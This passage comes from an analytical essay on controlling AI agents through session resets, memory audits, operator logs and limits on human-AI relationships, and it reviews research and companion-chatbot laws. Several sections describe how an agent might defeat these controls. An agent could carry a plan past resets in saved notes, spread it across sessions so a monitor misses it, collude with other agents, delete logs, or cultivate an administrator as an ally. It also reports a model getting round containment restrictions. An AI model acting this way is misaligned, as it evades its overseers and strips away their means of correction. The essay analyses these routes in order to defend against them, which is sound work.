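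The measurements are also very uncertain at the lengths that matter here. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and one of its researchers called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Lee reports. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early growth is therefore a poor basis for predicting when a given cap will fail.

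That uncertainty shouldn't reassure anyone, because progress is continuing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success from March to October rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so even a good average wouldn't give an operator a safe cap for every job.

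Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, and that horizons at 80% reliability are much shorter. That is a fair complaint for someone who wants to rely on an agent. The shorter horizons are less reassuring about a dangerous plan, because an agent that can try again in every session may need to succeed only once.

Suppose each fresh session has a chance $p$ of completing the plan, and each failure has a chance $d$ of getting the agent caught. The chance that it eventually succeeds before anyone catches it is

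$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If one session in ten would succeed and the operator catches half of all failures, the plan succeeds about 18% of the time. If the operator catches only one failure in twenty, it succeeds about 69% of the time. The reset helps the operator by stopping the agent from learning from its failures, which keeps $p$ from rising, but the result depends at least as much on detection.

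Resets can make a plan harder to detect. OpenAI found that each of an agent's steps can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, and it built a monitor that reviews the whole run. A monitor that reviews one short session at a time may miss a pattern spread over several. This is another reason to keep a full log even when the agent's memory is reset.

### Drexler's case for bounded tasks

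A time cap interrupts a long task, whereas Drexler wanted to avoid giving an AI such a task at all. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) gives the clearest short account of his argument, though Ngo is a sceptic. In Ngo's summary, Drexler expects companies to build bounded services before anyone builds a single agent that pursues open-ended goals, and together these services could match or exceed people at a wide range of work. Each service would be short-sighted, meaning it would try to do well at its current task and have no stake in what happens afterwards.

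If that is right, a service loses very little by forgetting. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to remember yesterday's customer. Large aims would still need planning, and Drexler wanted people to break them into narrower ones, with AI help, and check the parts. Services could also compete with and criticise one another. Drexler conceded that this approach would mitigate the problem of controlling advanced AI but not solve it.

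One objection to session resets is that forgetting doesn't make an output safe. An agent with no memory can still write software with a dangerous flaw, and the flaw remains after the session ends. Harm can also happen within a short session. OpenAI's model needed only about an hour to get round the restrictions that should have kept its results inside the company, and no practical time cap would have stopped it. Drexler's best reply is that a service is limited in information and resources as well as time, and that it delivers finished work that someone can inspect before using. That seems right as long as inspecting the work is easier than doing it, but it is less convincing when the output runs to many thousands of lines that nobody has time to read.

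Ngo was more worried that services would together act as an agent. An overseer has to decide which services to use and combine their results. To do this for arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long sessions to carry out and monitor its plans. Resetting the services it manages would have little effect on the overseer itself. Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process, since a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategic advice only slows decisions down. The combined system might then receive an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

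One reply is that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. Ngo anticipated this and thought the remaining dispute was whether such an arrangement could compete with a unified agent. Another reply is that a group of services is still structurally different from a single agent because its members can check each other. Drexler argued on this point that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. The July 2026 evaluations are evidence against that, at least for agents running on the same or similar models. Drexler could fairly answer that near-identical agents are the most likely to cooperate and that the proposal calls for diverse ones. But a session reset doesn't make agents diverse, so the operator would also have to use different models.

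The third objection is that useful work needs state. Ngo's example was the essay itself. To write it, he needed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed and revised through months of reading and conversation, and it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rates agents without internal state as a low security risk, but its examples are systems such as bots that answer frequently asked questions. At the other extreme, the model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

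Defenders of bounded tasks can reply that the state doesn't have to belong to the agent. Work can continue from plain files that people can read, as Anthropic's engineers showed with software projects, and a person can keep the overall plan. This is a good answer for work that leaves a clear record of what is finished. It is less certain to work for a long mathematical argument, where much of the value may lie in half-formed ideas. Demand for long-running agents since 2019 has fit Ngo's view better than Drexler's. Companies now build agents that work for days or weeks because customers and researchers have uses for them.

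### What harmless memories do to an agent

Memory can also make an agent less safe when the agent has no plan and nobody is attacking it. This gives operators a separate reason to limit what it carries over.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues tested this in May 2026, in *Remembering More, Risking More*, with office assistants that answered email. Two settings, a medical practice and a university registrar, were invented and had about 4,000 messages each. A third used real mailboxes from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Counting unsafe replies over time would have been misleading, because Enron's email grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse, and violations rose even for an agent with no memory.

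The researchers therefore kept the test fixed and varied only the memory. They built up an agent's memory from the first 200 messages, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage they gave the agent the same 40 test messages without letting it save anything from them. They repeated this for eight memory designs and also had the same model answer every message without memory. An AI judge looked for unsafe replies, such as ones that leaked private information or made promises the agent had no authority to make. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe part came from what the agent had retrieved.

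In one example, an employee asks what severance pay to expect. The agent's memory has merged two legitimate emails about other people into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent replies, "You will receive £20,000." Nobody has authorised that promise, and neither email contains the figure.

The rate of memory-induced violations generally rose as memory filled for designs that searched widely through old messages, reaching about 30% to 50% in the two invented settings. The rate stayed around 10% to 20% for a design that kept only recent messages. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the messages changed the size of the effect for some designs but didn't remove the upward trend, so the main cause seems to be how much an agent has stored.

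These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers chose test messages that had already led at least one design to a violation in a pilot. A random set showed the same trend at a lower level. The judge was also too strict. A person checked 855 pairs of replies and found that half of the cases the judge had called memory-induced were false alarms. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors raise every rate equally and can't create a trend. That is plausible, but one common error was mistaking a person's own records for someone else's, and a fuller memory might create more opportunities for that error.

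In the human check, which gives a firmer comparison, the person judged 83 of the 855 replies without memory unsafe (9.7%), and 177 of the 855 with memory (20.7%). Memory roughly doubled the rate of unsafe replies in this deliberately difficult sample, but the 9.7% rate without it supports the objection that forgetting doesn't make outputs safe.

A second experiment used OpenClaw and SecLaw, agents that run on a developer's own computer and store their memory in plain files. The researchers filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine, unrelated work, then gave the agents 20 ordinary tasks in which they might expose a password. In all seven combinations of model and platform, exposure became more common as memory grew, and no agent ever flagged the problem. The increase was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6 and largest for the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4's exposure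 rate reached 10% on OpenClaw but 30% on SecLaw, so the platform matters as well as the model.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues think that safety instructions lose influence as more text surrounds them, and that a long record of routine work makes handling passwords seem normal. OpenAI saw something similar within single runs, where its models got worse at remembering instructions as the work went on. Training them to remember made longer runs safer, so a reset isn't the only remedy for this drift. Keeping only recent memories may be an easier one, judging by the office assistants, though it would discard older facts that an honest user still needs.

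## Can an agent's stored memory be audited reliably?

A short note in an agent's memory can carry a plan past a session reset, so resets need to be combined with memory audits. Current audit methods catch some bad entries but do poorly against those that look reasonable individually.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose the agent moving a company's billing records tries to save the note "Maria approved deleting the old records." But Maria, the finance manager, wrote that the agent could delete them once someone had tested the backup.

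An audit starts by recording who or what caused the entry. Microsoft's guidance for companies that build agents asks them to label every entry with its source, the identity behind it, the time and the model version. Here the label should point to Maria's message, so that a checker can compare the note with her words. But labels are often incomplete. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 entries that models had written from long conversations. For nearly half of them, the passages cited as the source did not fully support the entry. Searching the earlier conversation turned up the missing support in about 60% of those cases, so a checker needs the wider history as well as the label.

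The next step is to check an entry before storing it. Microsoft advises companies to confirm that the agent has permission to save the entry and that the user would want it saved, and to keep out passwords, payment details and government ID numbers altogether. An agent should store facts about someone's health or religion only if the user stated them explicitly. In June 2026 Microsoft described how its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, does part of this. Classifiers remove text that looks like planted instructions, and another check looks for explicit memory requests that don't match what the user intended. Maria's note could pass both, because it contains no planted instruction and concerns the task at hand. Finding the missing condition would require comparing the note with her message.

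The entry then gets an expiry date. Microsoft asks for a freshness check when the agent retrieves an entry, but doesn't ask for expiry dates. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, July 2026), a perspective piece rather than an experiment, does call for time-bounded entries, and describes "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. Maria's approval could reasonably expire when the move is finished. An expiry date removes a bad entry even if nobody recognises it as bad, though it removes good ones too.

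The agent's software checks the entry again at retrieval, when it can take into account what the agent is about to do, which wasn't known at storage. Maria's note does no harm while the agent is writing tests, but it matters a great deal when the agent is about to delete something. Microsoft recommends treating a retrieved memory as a candidate for the agent's context and never letting it override safety controls. *MemGuard* (2026) reports on 22 entries that a checker had wrongly accepted into active memory. The agent later retrieved 18 of them, 12 influenced an action, and 6 were linked to a failed task.

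Finally, someone may have to delete the entry, and the software should log the deletion. Microsoft wants a log of every time an agent creates, reads, changes or deletes an entry, with enough history to restore an earlier state. Even after an entry is deleted, its content may survive in summaries, search indexes and lessons that the agent drew from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks what each memory was derived from, so that deleting a memory also deletes those derived from it. This is much easier to do cleanly when the notes are short and separate. Forgetting 1% of the turns in a conversation erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

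### The agent's memory and the operator's logs

An agent's memory is meant to shape its later work, while the operator's log gives people a record of what the agent did. An operator can wipe the memory and keep the log, and normally should, because deleting a harmful entry would otherwise also destroy the evidence that it existed. Lin and colleagues require that restoring an earlier memory leave the audit history intact.

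The log also has to be stored where the agent can't alter or delete it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks an agent that installs updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either, or it could use the log to recover what a reset erased.

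A separate log lets the operator check some memories against the facts. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studied entries in which an agent records that a safety step has already been done, so that a later session can skip it. Their software accepts the claim only if the system's own record shows that the step ran. In their tests, it never blocked an honest claim, while a filter that judged entries by their wording lost a third of the legitimate cases, because honest and forged records can use the same words. The method works well for checking actions, such as testing a backup, but the system's record can't show whether someone would still approve of a deletion.

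Logs are also useful after something has gone wrong. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays a harmful episode several times, leaving out a different memory each time, to find which one caused the harm. It also searches for entries that contradict similar ones. The method worked very well when bad entries were rare. It failed once they made up about a quarter of the store, because removing one left others that supported the same behaviour, and bad entries no longer looked out of place. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm and knowing which entries the agent had retrieved.

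A complete log conflicts with privacy because it contains personal details that a user may have asked the agent to forget. Microsoft lists this conflict among the trade-offs of its approach. Lin and colleagues point to a partial solution, which is to record where an entry came from and what depended on it without keeping the deleted content.

### Why the memory should be text

These steps work only if somebody can read the memory. A reviewer can open a text file, compare a sentence with its source, and delete it without disturbing the rest. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* contrasts such memory with latent memory, which a system keeps in the model's internal states as large arrays of numbers. A reviewer could not open one of these arrays and read a line such as "Maria approved deleting the old records."

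Correcting a mistake is also harder. Lin and colleagues give the example of MemT-1.0, a system whose memory is a matrix that changes with each update. To correct a fact, an auditor would need evidence of which updates led the system to recall it. Auditors could still question the agent to see what it seems to remember, but they would find only what they thought to ask about.

Some systems keep readable text along with cached numbers that the model computed from it. Auditing only the text can miss information in the numbers, which can carry traces of the circumstances in which the model produced them. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system sometimes made different decisions depending on whether it reused the cached numbers or recomputed them from the same text.

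Developers have reasons to want latent memory anyway. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) describes it as "largely opaque and difficult to interpret" but able to preserve fine detail without filling up the context. Most agent memory is still text, and an operator who relies on audits has good reason to keep it that way, even at some loss of performance.

### How harmless entries mislead together

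Checking an agent's stored notes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are read together. For example, an agent might have stored ten notes about headaches. In several of them a user reports that coffee helped, one is a forum post in which other people agree, and none mentions a medical condition or a limit on caffeine. Each note may accurately record what somebody said, so a checker reading them individually would find nothing wrong. An agent that reads all ten could still conclude that coffee is the right answer for a person whose headaches need a doctor. The notes leave out the warnings and the failures, and ten people agreeing looks like strong evidence even if they all overlooked the same thing.

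Agents also combine true facts into false claims. In one conversation that Liu and Zhao examined, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The model saved a memory that she was actively building the academy with her friends' support. In controlled tests, one checking model caught only about one in ten false combinations when the details came from several different passages. The models accepted 65% to 88% of false combinations made from plausible details, but only 0% to 10% when the researchers replaced those details with irrelevant ones. The checkers seem to have taken the plausibility of the parts as support for the whole.

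Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, measured how misleading memories affect an agent's behaviour. Their benchmark, released in April 2026, covers 36 types of risk in 7 domains: healthcare, mental health, finance, food safety, privacy, transport and customer service. It has 108 cases in which a user asks for advice and 83 workflow tasks in which the agent uses tools such as email. The agent's memory contains both sound and misleading entries. Each case runs for three rounds, during which the agent's own responses are added to its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about caution.

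The most informative comparison is with no memory. In the first round of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 27% of the time without memory and 67% with it. For two Qwen models, the rate rose from 51% to 85% and from 43% to 84%. On the workflow tasks, memory made almost no difference. The two Qwen models failed about 78% of the time with or without it, so memory doesn't explain their failures there.

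The table averages the published results for nine models on the question tasks. Biased feedback could affect answers only after the first round.

| Share of unsafe answers | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 3 with biased feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 76.2% | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| Safety instructions | 55.5% | 54.5% | 69.6% |
| Memory correction and web search | 38.3% | 35.4% | 49.9% |

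The safety instructions told the model to examine its memories critically and reject unsafe advice. With them, the model gave fewer unsafe answers to questions, but more than half were still unsafe. On the workflow tasks, the instructions reduced the average failure rate only from 76% to 72% in the first round and from 84% to 83% in the third.

Letting the model rewrite misleading entries worked better, but on the question tasks it could also search the web, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A drawback is that the agent corrects its own memory, which DeChant thought an agent should never be able to do. If the concern is that the agent may be hiding something, a separate model should make the corrections. Most models also got worse at spotting misleading entries over successive rounds.

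All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be harder to mislead. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. The ranking of the defences is more likely than the percentages to apply to newer models and ordinary use.

### False alarms and misses

Even a fairly good checker raises mostly false alarms when harmful entries are rare. Suppose a company's agents save 10,000 entries a day, and one of them is harmful. The checker catches half of all harmful entries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days.

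Let $N$ be the number of entries, $H$ the number of harmful ones, $c$ the share of harmful entries that the checker catches and $f$ the share of harmless entries that it flags. The proportion of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{cH}{cH+f(N-H)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5+99.99} \approx 0.5\%$$

If each alarm takes three minutes to review, a reviewer spends about five hours a day on them and finds one harmful entry every two days. Another gets through in the same two days.

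Even if the checker caught every harmful entry, only 1% of its alarms would be real. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise that share to nearly 5%. Storing less helps even more. With the original checker, if the agents saved only 500 entries a day and one was still harmful, there would be about 5 false alarms and 9% of alarms would be real. This is a practical argument for minimal persistence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also found that even routine, harmless memories made agents less safe as they piled up, which is another reason to store less.

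Reviewers who see nothing but false alarms for days may start approving everything. To measure this, Kasneci and Kasneci suggest seeding errors and tracking how long each review takes. In a memory audit, seeding errors would mean planting known bad entries among the alarms and counting how many the reviewers catch. An operator who takes neither measurement has little idea whether the human review is working.

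The outlook is worse if there are several harmful entries. If the checker misses half of them independently, the chance that at least one of five gets past is

$$1-0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

A second check at retrieval that also catches half of harmful entries, again independently, would lower this to 76%. A single check would have to catch about 98% of them to keep it down to 10%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since five similar entries may all exploit the same weakness in the checker. In the extreme case, the checker either catches all five or misses all five. The chance that at least one gets past then falls from 97% to 50%, but the chance that all five do rises from 3% to 50%. If a single note is enough to continue a plan, the operator should worry about the 97% chance that at least one gets past independent checks. If the notes mislead only in combination, shared weaknesses are the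 bigger danger. A second check by the same model may add very little, because it may miss the same entries.

A checker that catches half the bad entries and flags only 1% of the good ones would do better than some that researchers have tested. Liu and Zhao had three mid-sized open models check 391 real memory entries, 313 of which the conversation supported. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers let through 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries and kept 84% to 97% of the valid ones. The one that caught the most unsupported entries also rejected 6% of the valid ones, which would mean around 600 false alarms a day at 10,000 entries a day. These results are only a rough guide, because an unsupported entry isn't necessarily harmful and a stronger model might do better.

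More thorough checking doesn't reliably help either. The researchers asked the models to verify four extra details, all of them true, and each extra question gave the models another chance to reject something correct. One model's acceptance rate for valid entries fell from 93% to 3% and another's fell from 97% to 36%, while the third's hardly changed.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that unwanted goals carried over between sessions in 71% of runs. Having a model audit the memory reduced this to 34%, and removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%. An audit that halves the risk may be well worth doing, but an operator can't assume a memory is safe because it passed.

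Even a better checker might not catch some entries that could be misused. A note that a manager responds well to arguments about cost may be accurate and properly sourced, and it would be useful both to an honest assistant and to an agent that wanted to manipulate the manager. The same is true of a note about which servers the weekly review leaves out. A checker can judge whether such notes are true and where they came from, but it can't tell from the text how a later session will use them.

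Operators can restrict what an agent may write. A progress file in which the agent can only mark features as finished or unfinished leaves much less room for a hidden plan than a page of free text. Operators can also have people approve a small set of notes and then freeze it. Lin and colleagues cite a system called VerificAgent that works this way. Freezing the notes stops the agent from rewriting them, but it suits stable knowledge about a job better than a project that changes every day.

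## Do limits on long-running relationships reduce attachment and influence?

Wiping an agent's memory changes only one side of a relationship, because the person still remembers the agent. At least two randomised trials have compared models with and without memory of the person, and in both, memory affected attachment much less than one might expect.

### A month with and without memory

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

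The researchers randomised the model's memory, the topic of conversation and the model's manner. For half the participants in the month-long study, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations, and for the other half it started fresh each day. The topic was either emotional and personal matters or British policy. The model's manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". A relationship-seeking model joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the person.

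To set the manner, the researchers used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a trait. If $h$ stands for those numbers at one layer of the model and $v$ for the vector, the altered model runs with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ was $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ or $1$. Positive values made the model warmer and negative values made it cooler.

Participants noticed the memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory had no detectable effect on most outcomes. The table compares the three changes.

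| Effect, in points on a 0–100 scale | Warm rather than cool manner | Emotional rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| Seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | None detected | None detected |
| Helpful | None detected | −4.3 | None detected |

A warm manner also increased attachment, raising separation distress (sadness that the week's conversations were over) by 6.0 points and the wish for future AI companionship by 5.8. Emotional topics increased reliance more than a warm manner did (8.6 points against 2.7). Reliance covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having acted on its advice.

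A warm manner can make a model seem to remember people even when it doesn't. Among people whose model had no memory, those given a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them than those given a cool version. Deleting an agent's memory may therefore do little to prevent attachment if the agent stays warm and people still talk to it every day. The trial had about 1,000 people in each memory group, enough to detect a three-point shift on the friend scale, so it would probably have detected a large effect on attachment too.

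The evidence that repeated contact matters is weaker, because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the month-long study or the single session. At the end, participants could spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one session, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Within each study, the researchers randomised how warm the AI's manner was. In the single-session study, a warm manner had no detectable effect on the wish for AI companionship a month later (1.3 points, against 5.8 in the month-long study). This suggests that attachment needs repeated contact, but it is still a comparison between two separate studies.

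The trial has other limits. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was already well behind the best models, and its memories came from short chats on assigned topics. Years of shared work might create a stronger bond. The trial is also better evidence about attachment than about influence. Each week participants discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those results would show directly whether memory makes an AI more persuasive, but Kirk and colleagues held them for a separate paper.

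### What memory may change instead

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial from Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a model about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's model had no memory, another's received summaries of earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile drawn from a questionnaire. Participants felt closer to the model with each session and more inclined to take its advice, but memory did not speed up either change.

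The number of personal details in people's messages did seem to rise faster when the model had memory. In a final task, people whose model had memory also accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. Both results come from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they could be due to chance.

The case for limiting memory may rest more on reducing influence than on preventing attachment. A reset may do little to stop someone growing fond of an agent, but it can prevent the agent from using what the person disclosed in earlier conversations. That would give people some protection against an agent that tried to pressure them.

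Resetting the model's memory didn't seem to protect people's other relationships either. After five days, participants felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, whether or not their model had memory of past sessions. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so the change might have another cause.

### The other four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but not memory. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start.

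This correlation is the most natural argument for a time cap, but it doesn't show that talking for longer made people lonelier. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the minimum, and someone who was becoming lonely might well have talked for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

For the same amount of use, people who spoke with an emotionally engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed, which appears to contradict the finding that a warm manner increases attachment. But the voice also led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people at equal usage leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping them talking, so this result doesn't show that an engaging voice is safe.

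Shi, Fang and colleagues make better use of the randomisation in a 2026 reanalysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They looked at whether the same participants would choose an AI for discussing personal issues. Over the month, the share who would rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to pick their own, but hardly changed among those assigned topics such as history and technology. Since the researchers assigned the topics at random, what people talk about with an AI clearly matters, not just how often they talk.

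Even one conversation can shift this preference, at least briefly. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes sharing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. This short-term result doesn't conflict with the finding that how a single session was conducted had no detectable effect a month later.

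Both month-long trials found that a few minutes of daily contact can change how people relate to AI, especially when the conversations are personal. Neither trial gives much reason to think that having the AI forget past conversations would prevent this.

### Reports of delusional spirals

Stories from 2025 seem to point the other way. In the months after ChatGPT began drawing on past chats that April, journalists described people who had fallen into delusional spirals, long exchanges in which a chatbot affirms a false belief and helps elaborate it. Some accounts blamed the memory upgrade. Seven lawsuits filed in California that November listed persistent memory, simulated empathy and flattery among the features that had allegedly harmed users.

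Memory could add to a chatbot's influence. A person who opens a new chat would normally get a fresh reaction to an odd idea, but a chatbot that draws on last week's conversations may continue from the same premise. In a May 2025 case reported by *The New York Times*, a Canadian man spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. His confidence broke after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which had none of that history and rated the chance that it was true as near zero.

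But anecdotes and legal complaints can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of everything else that changed. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Flattery alone could explain many of the cases. When Kirk and colleagues steered their model from very cool to very warm, a measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The reports also don't show how many similar users came to no harm.

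The reports are a good reason to study people at unusual risk, whom a trial of the general population can easily miss, but they aren't strong enough to overturn the trials' finding about most users. Still, for someone already in a spiral, an easy way to get an answer from a model without the conversation history seems clearly worth having.

### Time caps and break reminders

Lawmakers have mostly limited how long people can use chatbots and required reminders that they are talking to a machine. California's first companion chatbot law required a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knew were minors, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. On 10 September 2026 the state's governor signed a replacement, SB 1119, which includes a new statute, Adam's Law. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*,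 the default settings for children allow at most one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turn off push notifications and persistent memory. The memory rule has exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent or guardian can change the defaults. Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

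New York's rule is simpler. It covers users of all ages, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Since November 2025, AI companions have had to notify users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The law's text, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), doesn't require the notice to suggest a break. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

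China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must not design a service to replace real social contact or induce addiction, and must not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder for every two consecutive hours of use. It must also let people leave without trying to keep them talking.

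None of the trials above tested a time cap or a reminder, and there has been little time to study the newest rules. But the trials give reasons to doubt that the legal thresholds would prevent ordinary attachment. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes total 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes over the month. A child in California could have that much contact in one or two days without reaching the default limit. The average participant in the ChatGPT trial used it for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over 28 days, and would have seen no New York reminder after the one at the start.

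The laws may still help the heaviest users, for whom they seem intended. Under a two-hour cap, someone who talks to a companion for six hours a day would have four more hours for sleep and other people. Such a cap is a reasonable response to compulsive use, but it is poorly suited to preventing persuasion that happens gradually.

Limiting how often people talk to an agent might do more, since a warm manner seemed to have lasting effects only with repeated contact. But the trials didn't randomly assign people to talk daily, weekly or monthly, so no one can know where to set such a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues found that shifts in opinion mostly fade, and attachment might fade in the same way if the gaps between conversations were long enough.

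Reminders that the AI isn't human may do little to prevent attachment, because participants in these trials already knew that and grew attached or came to prefer AI anyway. A reminder could still interrupt a long session at a useful moment, and it takes almost no effort to add.

California's decision to turn off memory for children also goes beyond the evidence from the trials, which tested adults. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns that shared history can deepen emotional bonds and recommends giving users clear ways to delete memories and start afresh. Teenagers may well respond to memory more strongly than adults do, but protecting their privacy would be a good reason for the rule even if they don't.

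If an AI agent were planning to seize power, the exemptions in these rules would matter more than the thresholds. California exempts certain workplace, customer service and technical assistance chatbots, and China exempts work assistants. An agent that spends a year helping the same administrator would probably fall outside both sets of rules, even though an administrator would be a far more useful ally to it than a lonely teenager.

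### A less intimate manner

The trials support changing an agent's manner more strongly than they support any other limit on relationships. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites earlier evidence, a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which deliberate relationship-building behaviour affected how much people liked and trusted an artificial agent and wanted to continue with it. Kirk and colleagues add that users found an AI with a cool manner no less helpful. They found it 11 points less engaging at first, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session as people tired of the warm versions and got used to the cool ones.

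However, an operator could easily get the amount of warmth wrong. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, $\lambda = 0.5$, and fell at the warmest, perhaps because people found it overbearing. A rule against only the most effusive behaviour could therefore push a very warm model towards the setting that creates the most attachment. To reduce attachment, the model would have to be cooler than most assistants already are; the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale. But at the coldest setting, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

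How well a model keeps its assigned manner also depends on how the operator sets it. In simulated conversations, users asked the model partway through to behave differently, for example to talk like a close friend. Models given their manner through written instructions mostly complied, shifting by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But steering requires access to a model's internals, which a company renting a model from someone else usually doesn't have.

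A cool manner reduces the attachment people form by accident in ordinary use. But an agent with aims of its own could try to win someone over by being warm whenever it expected nobody to check, so operators would also need to monitor its conversations.

### Planned endings

A planned ending is a date, set in advance, when a person and an agent stop interacting. It limits how long attachment can build up, but it can also cause distress. In the month-long trial, separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Most of those who chose to say goodbye, however, did not feel worse about the AI afterwards. The participants were ordinary adults who knew from the start that the study would end.

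People who have chosen an AI companion may take its loss much harder. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about the app Character.AI, found emotional attachment in about a fifth of the posts. Some users described intense grief when a chatbot disappeared or became inaccessible. China's rules require providers to give notice before closing a service, which seems a sensible minimum.

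Someone whose relationship with one agent ends may quickly become attached to the next. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) found that people's feelings about their own AI companion strongly predicted how they saw a new, generic chatbot not designed for companionship. This could partly be because some people like chatbots in general.

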